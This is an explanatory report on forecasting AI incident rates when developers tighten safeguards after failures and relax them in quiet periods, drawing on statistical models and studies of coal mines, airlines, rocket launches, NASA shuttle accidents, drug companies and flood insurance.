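# Forecasting AI failures when developers react to each incident and relax in quiet periods

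## What does it mean for a failure rate to react to its own history?

A forecast of AI failures estimates how often AI systems will cause harm, or nearly cause it, over some future period. Insurers use these forecasts to set premiums, and developers and regulators use them to decide how much supervision a system needs. Analysts usually count past incidents, divide by the amount of use, and assume the rate will stay the same. This method is less reliable when the people who build, use or regulate a system change their behaviour in response to what has already happened, because part of the count then comes from conditions that no longer hold.

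### The constant-rate forecast

An incident is an event in which a system caused harm or nearly did. Exposure is the amount of use during which a failure could have occurred. For a self-driving car, it is miles driven. For AI agents, which carry out tasks with other software, *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) suggests hours of task time or the number of times the agent uses a tool. The failure rate is the expected number of incidents per unit of exposure.

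Suppose a company has an AI agent that pays suppliers' invoices. Last year the agent handled 2 million invoices, and eight times it sent or nearly sent money to a fraudster's account. That is four incidents per million invoices. If the company expects 3 million invoices next year, the forecast is 12 incidents.

This arithmetic is based on the Poisson process, the standard description of events that occur at random at a steady average rate. If λ is the expected number of incidents over a period of use, the chance of exactly k incidents is e^(−λ)λ^k/k!, and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−λ). Over the next 100,000 invoices λ is 0.4, so the chance of at least one incident is about 33%. *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* (2026), a paper on software security, proposes the same formula for serious security incidents, partly because an organisation can check the result against its own incident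 counts.

Even with a true average of 12 incidents a year, the count would vary by chance, falling between 6 and 19 in about 95% of years. The average is also uncertain, because eight incidents in 2 million invoices are compatible with any true rate from roughly 1.7 to 7.9 per million.

The forecast is valid only if the rate per unit of exposure stays the same (statisticians call such a process stationary) and the incidents in one stretch of use don't affect the number in the next. Under these conditions, the chance of an incident in the next 100,000 invoices is 33% whether the last one happened yesterday or ten months ago. Long gaps still occur by chance. At four incidents per million invoices, the average gap is 250,000 invoices, and one gap in twenty exceeds 750,000.

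Analysts of advanced AI make the same assumption, often as a deliberate simplification. To model catastrophic AI losses, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) start in *Dark Speculation* with a Poisson process with a constant rate and attach a random loss to each event. They call this a simplistic model from the insurance world and note that far more complicated ones exist. A simple model may be all the data can support for disasters that have never happened. But the second condition is doubtful when a product has a record of incidents and its developer reads it.

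### Fixes after incidents, relaxation in quiet periods

Suppose the invoice agent pays a fraudster in March. The company then adds a rule requiring a phone call to the supplier for any change to its bank details. The rule is a fix, which here means any response to an incident, whether it changes the system, its operation or its oversight. If the rule works, the failure rate falls.

A quiet period follows, which is a stretch of exposure without a recorded incident. By autumn the phone calls seem a waste of time. Some customers switch the rule off, others let a junior clerk tick the box, and the failure rate rises again although nobody has changed the software.

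Saying that a rate "reacts" is shorthand for these decisions by people. More precisely, the rate is history-dependent if, with everything else equal, it would now be different had the March incident not happened, or had it happened at another time. Mathematicians work with the intensity, which is the failure rate at a given moment conditional on everything that has happened up to then. In *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026), for example, the intensity is a baseline plus a term for past errors that fades with time.

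Neither reaction is automatic. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) points out that collecting incident reports does not in itself reduce risk. Somebody has to find the cause and change something, and sometimes nobody can. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contrasts self-driving cars with deepfakes, which are fabricated images, video or audio of real people. After a fatal crash in 2018, Uber immediately suspended all its autonomous driving. But no single company controls deepfake tools, and no regulator can recall copies that anonymous users already hold.

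A response to an incident can also increase risk. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026) models competing AI developers. In the model, a safety warning prompts defensive action, which lowers the chance of an accident, but it can also lead a rival to speed up its research, which raises that chance. Warnings that a firm issues without any outside reward always reduce the overall risk in the model, but if someone pays firms to report, their warnings may not. The model covers only warnings, but a public incident can give a competitor the same kind of information.

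Researchers who simulate AI markets disagree about whether past incidents raise or lower the chance of new ones. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) gives each provider a 20% base chance of an incident in each round and adds two percentage points for every major or critical incident in the previous 15 rounds, up to a limit of ten points. Older incidents stop counting so that a provider's safety culture can recover. A simulation based on the invoice company's story would instead lower the chance after each incident.

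*Methodology for Testing and Evaluation of Safety Analytics Approaches* (2022) describes a workplace safety simulator that models the decay of precautions. The share of tasks that workers perform unsafely rises steadily towards a worst-case level, starting from 28% in one example. These are modelling choices, so they show that people who think about safety find both patterns plausible, but they don't show which one a real AI product follows.

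### Changes that look like a reaction

A failure rate can rise or fall for reasons unrelated to earlier failures. The developer may release a new model, customers may start using the agent for payroll as well as invoices, or fraudsters may discover a new trick or move to an easier target. Such drift breaks the condition that the rate stays the same, but not the other condition, because the change would have happened even without the earlier failures.

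The same software update can be a fix if the developer makes it because of an incident, or drift if it was already scheduled, even if it arrives a week after an incident and gets the credit. Pan and colleagues treat retraining a model, revising its policy and tightening its permissions as repairs, much as an engineer would treat replacing a worn part. The reason for an update matters for forecasting because a company that responds to failures will probably respond to the next one, whereas a scheduled update is little evidence of what the next failure will lead to.

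In other cases the number of reported incidents changes but the failure rate does not. Abraham and colleagues list three quantities that a raw count of AI incidents combines: the true frequency of harm per unit of exposure, the scale of use, and how readily people notice and report harm. If the number of invoices doubles, so will the incidents. If a newspaper runs a series on payment fraud, customers who would have kept quiet will report problems.

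California's records of self-driving tests show how much exposure (here, miles driven) matters when comparing failures. Pan and colleagues analysed 479 disengagements (moments when a car left autonomous mode, which are not crashes) by four companies' cars between December 2017 and November 2019. Waymo had the most, 224, and Zoox had 58. But Waymo had 0.083 disengagements per thousand miles, while Zoox had 0.593.

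They then fitted a Poisson model to each company's monthly counts, with mileage as the exposure and a trend over calendar time. The rate per mile fell by about 7% a month at Cruise and about 14% a month at Pony AI, while the trend at Waymo and Zoox was indistinguishable from zero. The falls are evidence against a stable rate but not evidence of a reaction, because the model can attribute them only to calendar time. Engineers may have corrected the cause of each disengagement, the software may have improved on a schedule unrelated to the disengagements, or the cars may have moved to easier routes. To tell these explanations apart, an analyst would need to know what each company changed, when and why.

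### Repeat incidents and unequal risks

Lasting differences between people, or between products, can also look like a reaction. Statisticians met this problem a century ago. Haight (2001), in *Accident Proneness*, describes 647 women who worked on six-inch shells in British munitions factories in February and March 1918. If they had all had the same constant accident rate, about 406 would have had no accident in the period and about 8 would have had three or more. The actual numbers were 447 and 26.

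In 1920 the statisticians Major Greenwood and Udny Yule offered the explanation that each woman had her own fixed accident rate, and that these rates differed. A rival account, called contagion, gives all workers the same risk at the start and lets each accident change the risk of the next. Bates and Neyman (1952), in *Contributions to the Theory of Accident Proneness*, compared the two accounts, in a version where experience on the job also changes the risk. They found that both imply the same distribution of accidents over a single year, the negative binomial. Neyman (1979), in *Some Memorable Incidents in Probabilistic/Statistical Studies*, recalled this discovery as a shock. Coly, Yao and colleagues (2016), in *Distributions to model overdispersed count data*, add uneven reporting to the possible causes of such excess variation.

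Neyman's remedy was to count each person's accidents again in the following year, which separates many versions of the two accounts but not all. If every worker's rate is fixed, and the rates across workers follow a gamma distribution, as Greenwood and Yule assumed, then a forecaster's best estimate of the rate for a worker with k accidents in time t is (a + k)/(b + t), where a and b describe the spread of rates among workers. This estimate rises with each accident and falls with each quiet week, although the worker's rate never changes. If each worker's actual risk did change according to that formula, every possible accident record would have the same probability as it does under fixed rates, so more years of data would not help the forecaster tell the two accounts apart.

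The same holds for AI products as for workers. A product with many past incidents should get a higher forecast under either explanation, but preventing one incident would make the next less likely only under contagion.

### Experience, elapsed time and felt protection

Research on accidents offers three ideas about why safety changes within an organisation. A learning curve means that the failure rate falls as an organisation gains experience. Forgetting means that a safety gain fades with time after the experience that produced it. Risk compensation means that people who feel better protected take more risks, which offsets part of a safety gain.

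Learning, forgetting and risk compensation depend on different things. The invoice company's learning depends on how many invoices and failures its staff have dealt with, so they learn more in a busy month than in an idle one. Forgetting depends on the time since March. The engineer who investigated the fraud leaves, and the new one does not know why the phone call is there. Risk compensation depends on what customers believe about their protection. It can begin without a quiet period, even on the day of the fix, when a customer hears of the new rule and raises the limit for automatic payments from $5,000 to $50,000.

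Learning makes the failure rate depend on its own history only when the lessons come from the failures themselves. Staff who get better through practice would have improved without a single failure, so their progress counts as drift.

### One count, several forecasts

Suppose now that six of last year's eight incidents fell between January and June and two between July and December. The company's fix could explain the drop, but so could chance. If the rate was stable and each half-year brought a million invoices, a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would occur 29% of the time. Other explanations also fit, and they lead to different forecasts for next year's 3 million invoices.

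| What happened last year | Rate in December, per million invoices | Forecast for next year |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changed, and the split was luck | 4 | 12 |
| The fix worked and has held | 2 | 6 |
| The fix worked, but customers have since dropped the phone calls | 6 | 18 |
| Fraudsters moved to other targets | 2 | 6, if they stay away |
| 1.5 million of the 2 million invoices came before July | 4 | 12 |
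| From July, customers reported only one incident in three | 6 | 18, of which the company hears about 6 |

Monthly invoice volumes would show whether the fifth row applies, and an audit of a sample of payments could test the sixth. The second and third rows are harder to tell apart, because the fix worked in both and two incidents in six months are too few to show whether the rate has gradually risen again since. The company would have to look at its customers' current habits, such as how many still make the phone call.

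## After an accident, does the next one become less likely?

The invoice company's records are too short to show whether its fix worked. Mines, airlines and rocket operators have decades of records, and most studies of those records find that an accident makes the next one less likely, but that the effect fades. Estimates of the reduction range from almost nothing to 85%, and some of the apparent reduction may come from the statistical method.

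### The learning curve, with and without fading

The usual starting point is the learning curve, which makes the failure rate a power of accumulated experience:

R = a × E^(−b)

R is the failure rate, E is the experience so far, a is the failure rate when E equals 1, and b is the speed of learning. If b is zero, experience makes no difference. If b is 0.32, every doubling of experience cuts the rate by about 20%, because 2^(−0.32) is about 0.8. Taking logarithms gives a straight line, log R = log a − b log E. *Learning from Complexity* (Haunschild and Sullivan, 2002) recounts that early researchers found this pattern in production, where the logarithm of the cost per unit fell steadily as the logarithm of total output rose.

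In this form experience never wears off. To let it fade, analysts give older experience less weight:

E = w₁n₁ + w₂n₂ + w₃n₃ + …

Here n₁ is the experience gained in the past year, n₂ that of the year before, and so on, and the weights w are smaller for older experience. Haunschild and Sullivan tried several sets of weights on airline accidents. The set that fit best gave full weight to accidents from the past year, two-thirds weight to those from the year before, one-third weight to those from the year before that, and no weight to older ones.

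Suppose the invoice company has had six incidents in each of the past three years and now has four per million invoices. Let experience, E, mean past incidents, and let b be 0.32. Without fading, E is 18 and stays at 18 after a year with no incidents, so the predicted rate stays at four per million. With the airline weights, E is 6 + 4 + 2 = 12 and falls to 0 + 4 + 2 = 6 after a quiet year. Halving E raises the predicted rate by about 25%, to five per million.

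The curve describes a reaction to failures only if E counts past failures, as it does here, rather than invoices handled. With E defined this way, the curve can't be used for a company with no past incidents, because E is zero and the rate is infinite. The airline and launch studies below fit other equations in which experience still accumulates and fades.

### Two studies of coal mines

The 85% figure comes from a study of US coal mining, Madsen's *These Lives Will Not Be Lost in Vain* (2009). It examined 938 fatal incidents across 20,864 mines from 1983 to 2006. Brigham Young University, where Madsen taught, reported that a fatal accident cut the chance of another at the same mine by about 85% over the next two years. The effect then faded, and after about five years the mine was as dangerous as before. Madsen could not establish the cause from the data, but suspected that deaths made people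 at the mine more alert to danger and that the memory was lost as workers left.

The change is small in absolute terms. An average mine has a fatal accident about once in 250 years, so an 85% cut lowers its annual chance from 0.4% to 0.06%. The estimate may also rest on few accidents. If the mines with the 938 fatal incidents had been average, they would have had seven or eight more in the following two years without the cut, and about one with it. Large mines have more accidents than small ones, so the true numbers were probably higher.

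Madsen found much weaker effects from other events. A minor accident lowered the chance of a fatal one at the same mine by 7% for a year. A fatal accident lowered the chance of another at any US mine by 2.5 to 3%. This effect was still present two years later. It strengthened after three or four years, probably because of tighter regulation, then tapered off.

The smaller percentage matters far more for a forecast of the industry's total. The 938 incidents average about 39 a year, so a 2.5% cut across the country would prevent about one fatal accident a year. The 85% cut at a single average mine would prevent less than a hundredth of one over two years. A nationwide effect that large after each fatal accident is surprising, and part of it may reflect the long decline in mining deaths, which had many causes.

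*Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining* (Gowrisankaran, He and colleagues, 2015) found almost the opposite pattern. The study used quarterly data on underground coal mines in 17 states from 2000 to 2014. Five of the mines had a disaster, defined as an accident with at least five deaths. The researchers excluded these mines, because physical damage could have changed their safety and output, and looked at other mines in the same state. They measured accidents per hour worked, adjusting for lasting differences between mines and for nationwide changes in each quarter.

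In the second year after a disaster, deaths per hour worked at the other mines were 80% lower, relative to the average, and less severe accidents were 18% lower. Coal output per hour of work fell by 11%. States with a disaster also had about 280 more coal-mining managers that year, although inspectors visited the nearby mines no more often than before. The lower output and additional managers are good evidence that mines changed how they worked, since a run of luck would not cause either. The researchers valued the lost output at two and a half times as much as the extra safety.

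The 80% figure is much less reliable than the 18%. Gowrisankaran and colleagues also estimated the death rate for each of the eight quarters before a disaster, and in three of them it was already significantly below its usual level. The disasters cannot have caused those earlier drops, and the researchers advise caution about the size of the effect. The estimates for less severe accidents show no early drop. The researchers found no effect on accidents of any kind beyond two years.

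After a death at the mine itself, the number of less severe accidents fell by 14% in the second year. Severe accidents, deaths and output did not change significantly, although inspections rose by 31% in the first year.

| Earlier accident | Madsen, 1983–2006 | Gowrisankaran and colleagues, 2000–2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Death at the same mine | Fatal accidents down about 85% for two years | Less severe accidents down 14% in the second year; no significant change in severe accidents or deaths |
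| Minor accident at the same mine | Fatal accidents down 7% for one year | No estimate |
| Fatal accident at another US mine | Fatal accidents down 2.5–3% | No estimate |
| Disaster elsewhere in the state | No separate estimate | Deaths down 80% and less severe accidents down 18% in the second year |

### Why the coal studies disagree

The two sets of results for other mines are compatible, because disasters can have a large effect nearby while ordinary deaths have a small effect on average. Madsen averaged over all fatal accidents in the country, most of which attract little attention outside the mine. Gowrisankaran and colleagues studied only disasters, which are well known where they happen. Google searches for "mining accident" in Utah peaked after a Utah mine collapsed in 2007, but barely rose after disasters in other states. The disaster study's method also removes any effect that a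 disaster has on the whole country at once, so Madsen's effect of 2.5 to 3% could not have been detected with it. However, the evidence for the large effect comes from only five disasters, two of them in the same year in neighbouring states.

The results for the mine where the death occurred are harder to reconcile. Because deaths are so rare, finding no significant change is only weak evidence against a fall in deaths. The average mine in the later study worked about 45,000 hours a quarter, at 0.3 deaths per million hours. At that rate, we would expect fewer than three deaths in total across 200 such mines in any one quarter after their accidents. Even if mines with a death were several times larger than average, a substantial fall could go undetected.

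Less severe accidents are common enough to measure, and they fell by only 14% after a death. Both this study and Madsen's therefore support forecasting some reduction after a death, but only Madsen's supports a figure near 85%. Managers may react more strongly to dangers that kill than to those that cause minor injuries, and mines may have changed between the two study periods.

### Airlines: which causes, and which companies?

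Airline records include many less serious events, so they offer more to learn from. Haunschild and Sullivan studied 310 US airlines that had 1,346 accidents and incidents from 1983 to 1997. An event counted as an accident only if it involved a death, a serious injury or substantial damage. They measured the number of accidents and incidents per 100,000 departures, which averaged 4.07.

Each additional event in an airline's past three years, weighted by the event's age, was associated with 0.041 fewer events per 100,000 departures. The difference is about 1% of the average rate and is barely statistically significant (standard error 0.020).

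The mix of causes mattered more. The researchers sorted causes into 23 categories and measured variety with the index −Σ p ln p, where p is the share of causes in each category. An event with a single cause scores 0, one with two mechanical faults and one pilot error scores 0.64, and one with three different kinds of cause scores 1.10. An increase of one standard deviation in variety within events went with 0.88 fewer events per 100,000 departures. An increase of one standard deviation in variety across an airline's events went with 1.66 fewer.

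One airline executive described how varied causes can help an airline learn from accidents. A pilot had taken off without de-icing the plane, and the ice caused an accident. Within a year, a maintenance crew forgot to replace the covers on two engines, which lost their oil in flight. The accidents seemed unrelated until the airline noticed that people had been hurrying both times because the company prized on-time departures. After either accident alone, it might have blamed the pilot or the mechanics. By contrast, past errors of one type were associated with fewer later errors of that type only among accidents with a single cause.

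The variety of causes and the number of events are hard to separate, because an airline with more events usually has more kinds of cause. Once the researchers included variety across events, the effect of the number of events shrank to 0.022 and was no longer significant.

They then split the airlines into specialists, which fly few types of aircraft, and generalists, which fly many. The coefficients below give the change in events per 100,000 departures for a one-unit increase in each variable.

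| | Specialists | Generalists |
|---|---|---|
| Average events per 100,000 departures | 7.42 | 2.82 |
| Own events in the past three years | −0.010 (not significant) | −0.911 |
| Variety of causes across events | −0.469 | −0.192 (not significant) |
| Industry experience (logarithm of miles flown by all airlines) | +1.290 (not significant) | −2.850 |

Haunschild and Sullivan suggest that a simple organisation can use complicated lessons, while a complex one already has too much information to handle. Generalists may also follow the rest of the industry more closely, or face more pressure from regulators.

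The generalists' coefficient of −0.911 is too large to take literally, because three past events would remove nearly the whole average rate of 2.82. Large airlines have many events because they fly so much, but their rates per departure are low (1.18 per 100,000 for the 12 largest, against 8.78 for the smallest class). The researchers adjusted for size, but a count of past events may still partly measure how large and well equipped an airline is.

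The effect of severity is less clear for airlines than for coal mines, where a death had far more effect than a minor accident. Across all airlines, those with more severe past events later had more events, and the relation was reversed only among specialists. Severe accidents may prompt more safety effort but also be more common at airlines that were already less safe.

Who is held responsible for an accident also seems to matter. *How airlines learn from airline accidents* (Kim and Rhee, 2017) used US data from 1990 to 2014 and found lower subsequent accident rates where a larger share of causes was attributed to the airline itself. The relation was stronger at airlines performing below their own targets. One possible explanation is that airlines have more control over internal causes, such as training, than over external ones, such as the weather.

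### Rocket launches: failures and successes

Rockets fail often enough for researchers to compare learning from failures with learning from successes. Madsen and Desai (2010), in *Failing to Learn?*, studied more than 4,600 orbital launches in nine countries from 1957 to 2004, of which 426 (about 9%) failed. They modelled the chance of failure with logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes, and allowed the effect of past launches to fade over time.

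Organisations that had failed before were less likely to fail again. *Making the Most of Failure*, strategy+business' summary of the study, reports that after one year they retained 89% of what they had learned from failures, but only 34% of what they had learned from successes. The University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010) reports that the researchers found little significant learning from success, but did not rule it out in other industries.

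If lessons fade at a constant yearly rate, launch operators lose half of what they learn from a failure in about six years, and half of what they learn from a success in less than eight months. Five years after a failure, they would still retain 56% of its lesson, whereas the coal mines Madsen studied had lost all of theirs by then. Slower fading is plausible because launch operators fail more often, document their failures heavily and employ specialists to study them.

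People can count a near miss as a success. In 2002 the space shuttle Atlantis lost a piece of foam insulation during launch but completed its mission, and NASA investigated very little. The next year a similar loss of foam destroyed Columbia and killed its crew of seven. A commission then reviewed 30,000 documents, conducted more than 200 interviews and recommended 29 changes. NASA could have learned much of the same technical information from the Atlantis launch.

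### Learning found in random numbers

A regression can appear to show learning from failure when there was none. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* demonstrates this with simulated data in which each of 1,000 outcomes had a 1% chance of failure, regardless of earlier outcomes. The researchers then applied a standard method that predicts each outcome from the running totals of past successes and past failures. In most of 1,000 repetitions, past failures appeared to make the next failure less likely, and the effect was statistically significant.

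Grouping the outcomes by the number of earlier failures shows why. Each group except the last is a run of successes that ends in a failure, because that failure starts the next group. Within each of these groups, the failure comes when the total of past successes is highest. In the regression, past successes therefore appear to raise the risk, and past failures appear protective to balance this. Running totals also drift in a way that makes the usual significance tests unreliable.

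The researchers repeated the exercise on US liver transplants, where failure meant that the patient died within a day. With the standard method, past deaths again appeared to protect later patients, but the effect was half as large as in random data. They then used a method without the flaw, based on the outcomes of the last few operations instead of a running total. In about 111,600 transplants, the risk of death was 0.74 percentage points higher, on a base of 1.18%, when the previous patient had died. Deaths further back made no difference.

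This test can detect only fast learning. Transplants at a centre were nine days apart on average, so the ten operations the researchers looked back over cover about three months. In the coal study by Gowrisankaran and colleagues, most of the response to a disaster came in the second year. A centre that took a year to change its procedures would have shown no learning in this test.

*The Empirics of Learning from Failure* lists both the airline study and the launch study among those with similar methods, but does not claim to refute them. The airline study is probably less vulnerable to the flaw, because it counts events over three years instead of using a running total. The launch study is more vulnerable, because the flaw makes organisations appear to learn more from failures than from successes, which is what Madsen and Desai found. The fading in their model should reduce the problem, but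 by an unknown amount. Until someone reanalyses the launch data with the safer method, the contrast between 89% and 34% is a weak basis for a forecast.

### Regression to the mean

The period after an unusually bad one is usually closer to average, because bad luck rarely repeats. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. It creates an apparent improvement whenever someone picks out the worst cases and checks them again later.

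If 1,000 mines each have a fixed 0.4% chance of a fatal accident every year, about four will have one this year. The expected number of accidents at those four mines next year is 0.016. That is more than 99% below this year's four, although no mine's risk has changed. The proper comparison is between their accident rate next year and the 0.4% chance each mine had all along, and it shows no fall.

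Gowrisankaran and colleagues largely avoid the problem. They estimate the quarter of the death separately and compare the following two years with quarters further away, so the accident itself does not inflate the baseline. For disasters, they exclude the affected mine altogether. Regression to the mean also cannot explain the pattern in Madsen's results, where the mines' risk was low for two years and then rose again. If only luck had changed, the rate would have returned to normal and stayed there.

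The airline study is more vulnerable to regression to the mean. Haunschild and Sullivan argue that this would have affected all kinds of accident, whereas they found fewer repeats of the same error only among accidents with one cause. Their argument answers the objection for repeated causes, but not for the total number of past events. When a model compares an airline with its own average, a few unlucky years raise that average and make ordinary years look like an improvement.

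Lasting differences between companies, like those between the munitions workers of 1918, have the opposite effect, and a study that ignores them can miss real learning.

### Closures, reporting and shared progress

If the most dangerous companies close after an accident, the remaining companies will have a better record even if nobody has learned anything. Gowrisankaran and colleagues tested for this and found no significant change in mine closures after a disaster in the same state. They contrast this with a study of oil drilling, where stricter liability reduced blowouts, apparently because operators left the business.

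Closure could matter more in Madsen's data. The 20,864 mines had 938 fatal accidents, at a rate of one per mine every 250 years, which implies that the average mine operated for only about 11 of the 24 years. A mine that shuts after a death cannot have a second one. A mine that stands idle for months cannot have one during that time either, so it will look safer unless the analyst counts accidents per hour worked. Many small airlines also entered and left the market between 1983 and 1997. These closures are a problem for forecasting how a company that stays open will behave, but not for forecasting the safety of a whole industry, which does improve when dangerous companies close.

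Changes in reporting affect counts of minor events most. A death is hard to hide, but some studies have found that US government data miss non-fatal workplace injuries, and Gowrisankaran and colleagues did not correct for this. Supervisors who fear attention after a disaster might record fewer small injuries, which would account for part of the 18% fall. In aviation, reported incidents rose substantially after the Federal Aviation Administration introduced computerised surveillance in 1984, so Haunschild and Sullivan analysed accidents separately from incidents. Each past accident was still associated with a drop in the accident rate of 0.070 per 100,000 departures, so reporting is unlikely to explain the whole result.

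Technical progress across an industry is easy to mistake for learning, because the number of past accidents grows while the accident rate falls. American Airlines' rate fell from 24.8 accidents per million departures in 1957–60 to 3.8 in 1981–86, and Delta's fell from 10.9 to 1.6 over the same years. When competitors improve together, the likely causes are ones they share, such as better aircraft, stricter rules and each other's experience. Haunschild and Sullivan accounted for this using the industry's total miles flown. In a further check, they used a separate term for every year, and their main results did not change. In Madsen's study, steady progress might explain part of the small nationwide effect, but it would not explain why risk at the same mine fell and then returned to its old level.

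Some of this shared progress is a reaction to accidents. An explosion killed more than 100 US coal miners in 1951, and Congress passed a mine safety act the next year. The acts of 1969 and 1977 also followed disasters, that killed 78 and 91 people. Laws like these change conditions at every mine, so a study that removes nationwide changes also removes the laws' effect and estimates only the local part of the reaction. The size of the national part is unclear. Congress passed another mine safety act in 2006, the year of two of the five disasters, and Gowrisankaran and colleagues found no measurable effect on severe accidents.

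## Do precautions weaken when nothing goes wrong?

At the coal mines Madsen studied, safety improved after a fatal accident, but the improvement was gone after about five years. Accident records alone don't show what people at the mines had stopped doing by then. Researchers who measured precautions directly, such as insurance purchases and drug trials, found that people usually become less careful as time passes without a failure. There is less evidence that failures then become more common. Among AI developers, the best-documented loosening of a safety commitment seems to have had more to do with competition than with a lack of recent incidents.

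### How caution fades

Caution can fade through staff turnover even if nobody changes their mind. If a company randomly loses a fifth of its staff each year, about a third of those who saw an accident are still there after five years.

Budgets shift because safety competes with other goals. *After catastrophic failure, why don't some organizations learn?*, in Becker's Hospital Review, summarises management researcher Francisco Polidoro's explanation. After a serious failure, the public, customers and regulators press a company to be safer. Then their attention moves on, and new products or cost cuts seem more urgent.

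Near misses can also make people less careful if they count them as successes, as NASA did when Atlantis lost foam in 2002.

Another mechanism is what the sociologist Diane Vaughan called the normalisation of deviance. Engineers find a part performing outside its expected limits and decide it is safe to continue. When nothing bad happens, their decision becomes a precedent, and the next deviation is easier to accept. Vaughan writes in *System Effects* that NASA's managers and engineers obeyed the rules, and that this convinced them they had done everything possible. An auditor looking only for broken rules could therefore have missed the problem, which popular summaries often wrongly describe as breaking safety rules and getting away with it.

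Turnover and budget changes depend mainly on how much time passes, while near misses and precedents build up with use. Before the Challenger disaster, the space shuttle flew 24 times in less than five years. An AI agent that pays 2 million invoices a year pays 24 in about six minutes. If people's confidence grows with the number of uneventful uses rather than with time, they could come to trust an AI agent far sooner than NASA came to trust the shuttle.

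### Challenger and Columbia

The space shuttle Challenger broke up shortly after launch in January 1986 because hot gas burned past the O-rings, the rubber seals in its booster rockets. Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth in February 2003, after a piece of foam had damaged its wing. Vaughan, on the staff of the board that investigated Columbia, found nearly the same history behind both accidents. Engineers first saw O-ring erosion on the second shuttle flight and foam damage on the first, and for years they judged both problems safe to fly with.

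The shuttle team had misleading evidence. A flight with damage was often followed by one with less or none, so they believed they had fixed the problem. They dismissed some incidents as too unusual to happen again. When damage became frequent, they took it as a sign that the shuttle was behaving as predicted. Each safe return made them more confident that the shuttle was safe, although it was weak evidence. If each flight had a 1 in 50 chance of disaster, there would still be a 62% chance of 24 safe flights in a row.

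After the Challenger accident, NASA reviewed every problem on its list of critical items, began tracking anomalies over time, and included astronauts in the final launch decision, among other changes. Yet the Columbia investigators found many of the same weaknesses, and the years without an accident explain only some of them.

A presidential commission had asked NASA for a safety office with direct authority over all of the agency's safety work. NASA created the office without that authority, and the local safety offices still got their money from the activities they were supposed to check. NASA made other changes, but they did not last. Funding rose after the accident and later fell, so NASA cut the safety staff it had added and left more of the work to contractors. The shuttle also had to meet a new schedule for the International Space Station. Meanwhile, successful flights revived the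 belief that the shuttle was a routine vehicle, which made the cuts look reasonable.

Only the revived belief is clearly a reaction to a quiet period. Vaughan writes that nobody can know to what extent NASA simply forgot, and warns that blaming forgetting overlooks steady pressure from outside an organisation. A budget cut that Congress would have made regardless of the shuttle's record counts as drift rather than a reaction.

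Hindsight also distorts the story, because the changes after Challenger may have prevented other accidents without anyone noticing. And two disasters at one agency are too few to show how quickly precautions usually fade.

### Drug companies after a serious error

Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015), in *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*, drew a general theory from the two shuttle accidents. In their theory, a serious error pushes an organisation towards safety and away from other goals, such as efficiency or innovation. As the memory of the error fades, the other goals return and lead to the next error. The organisation therefore swings between safety and its other goals instead of becoming steadily safer.

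The researchers tested this theory on all the companies that introduced drugs approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from 1997 to 2004 (UT Austin News, *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes*, 2016). Of the 146 companies, 48 (33%) had a serious error, which could be the FDA refusing to approve a new drug, the FDA adding a boxed warning to a drug's label, or safety problems forcing a drug off the market. The researchers measured attention to innovation by patent applications, and attention to safety by drug testing and by scientific articles connected to new clinical trials.

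After a serious error, companies applied for significantly fewer patents, tested more and published more articles. These changes faded within the eight years of the study. Polidoro said that no data point in the sample supported the idea that a company can be equally good at two competing goals.

Unlike the accident studies, this study measures what companies did, not only how often they failed. However, forgetting may not explain all of the fading. If the FDA refuses to approve a drug, the company may have to run more trials before it can apply again. Testing would then rise after the error and fall when the trials ended, even if the company's managers stayed just as careful.

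It is harder to show with these data that fading caution leads to the next error. If every company had the same constant chance of a serious error, and a third had at least one in eight years, only about nine of the 146 would have had two or more. Unless repeat errors were much more common than that, few companies went through the whole cycle of error, caution, relaxation and another error.

Liu and Triantis, in *A Dynamic Model on Organizational Learning and Forgetting based on "Serious" Errors*, turned the theory into a simulation. In their model, an error draws attention to safety, and the attention then shrinks by a constant proportion per month. Safety knowledge, K, follows attention up and down with a delay. The chance of an error is:

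P = γ × (1 − 1/(1 + e^(−p(K − χ))))

Here γ is the highest possible chance of an error, χ is a safety threshold, and p sets how steeply the chance falls as knowledge, K, rises. Suppose γ is 10%, p is 1 and χ is 5. A company with K = 7 has a 1.2% chance of an error. If K falls to 5 during a quiet period, the chance rises to 5%, and at K = 3 it is 8.8%.

In the simulation, companies that strongly emphasize safety make fewer errors and so learn less from failure. The model uses no new data, and its creators built the fading into it. It is useful for working out what follows if the theory is right, but it is not evidence for the theory.

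### Flood insurance, near misses and calm markets

Changes in precaution are easier to measure with flood insurance, because policies can be counted and buying one doesn't affect the chance of a flood. *Learning about an Infrequent Event* (Gallagher, 2014) tracked insurance purchases in US communities before and after large regional floods. The number of policies rose by about 9% in the year after a flood, then declined steadily, returning to its earlier level after about nine years.

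News coverage alone had some effect. In communities that had not flooded but shared a television market with one that had, purchases rose by about a third as much. Of the several models of how people learn about risk that Gallagher compared, the best fit was one in which people update their beliefs sensibly but forget past floods or have incomplete information about them. Both explanations are plausible. Newcomers to a town, for example, may never have heard of its last flood. In either case, the town becomes less prepared even though the danger has not changed.

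In an experiment reported in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008), students and NASA staff assessed the manager of an unmanned space mission who had made questionable decisions under time pressure. Some participants read that the mission succeeded, others that it failed, and others that it was a near miss, escaping failure only by luck. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and much more highly than after a failure.

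In another experiment, participants decided whether a Mars rover should keep driving in dangerous weather. Those who knew of earlier near misses were more willing to drive on than those without that information, even though the near misses should have worried them. These were single decisions in an exercise, so they cannot show how long the effect would last in an organisation that investigates its near misses.

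Financial market data link calm periods to greater risk-taking and later failure. *Learning from History* (Danielsson, Valenzuela and Zer, 2018) used up to 211 years of data from 60 countries to compare volatility, which is how much share prices swing, with its long-run trend. Long periods of unusually low volatility made a banking crisis more likely, but the overall level of volatility did not predict crises. Lending and borrowing grew during the calm years, as we would expect if people take more risks when the world seems safe.

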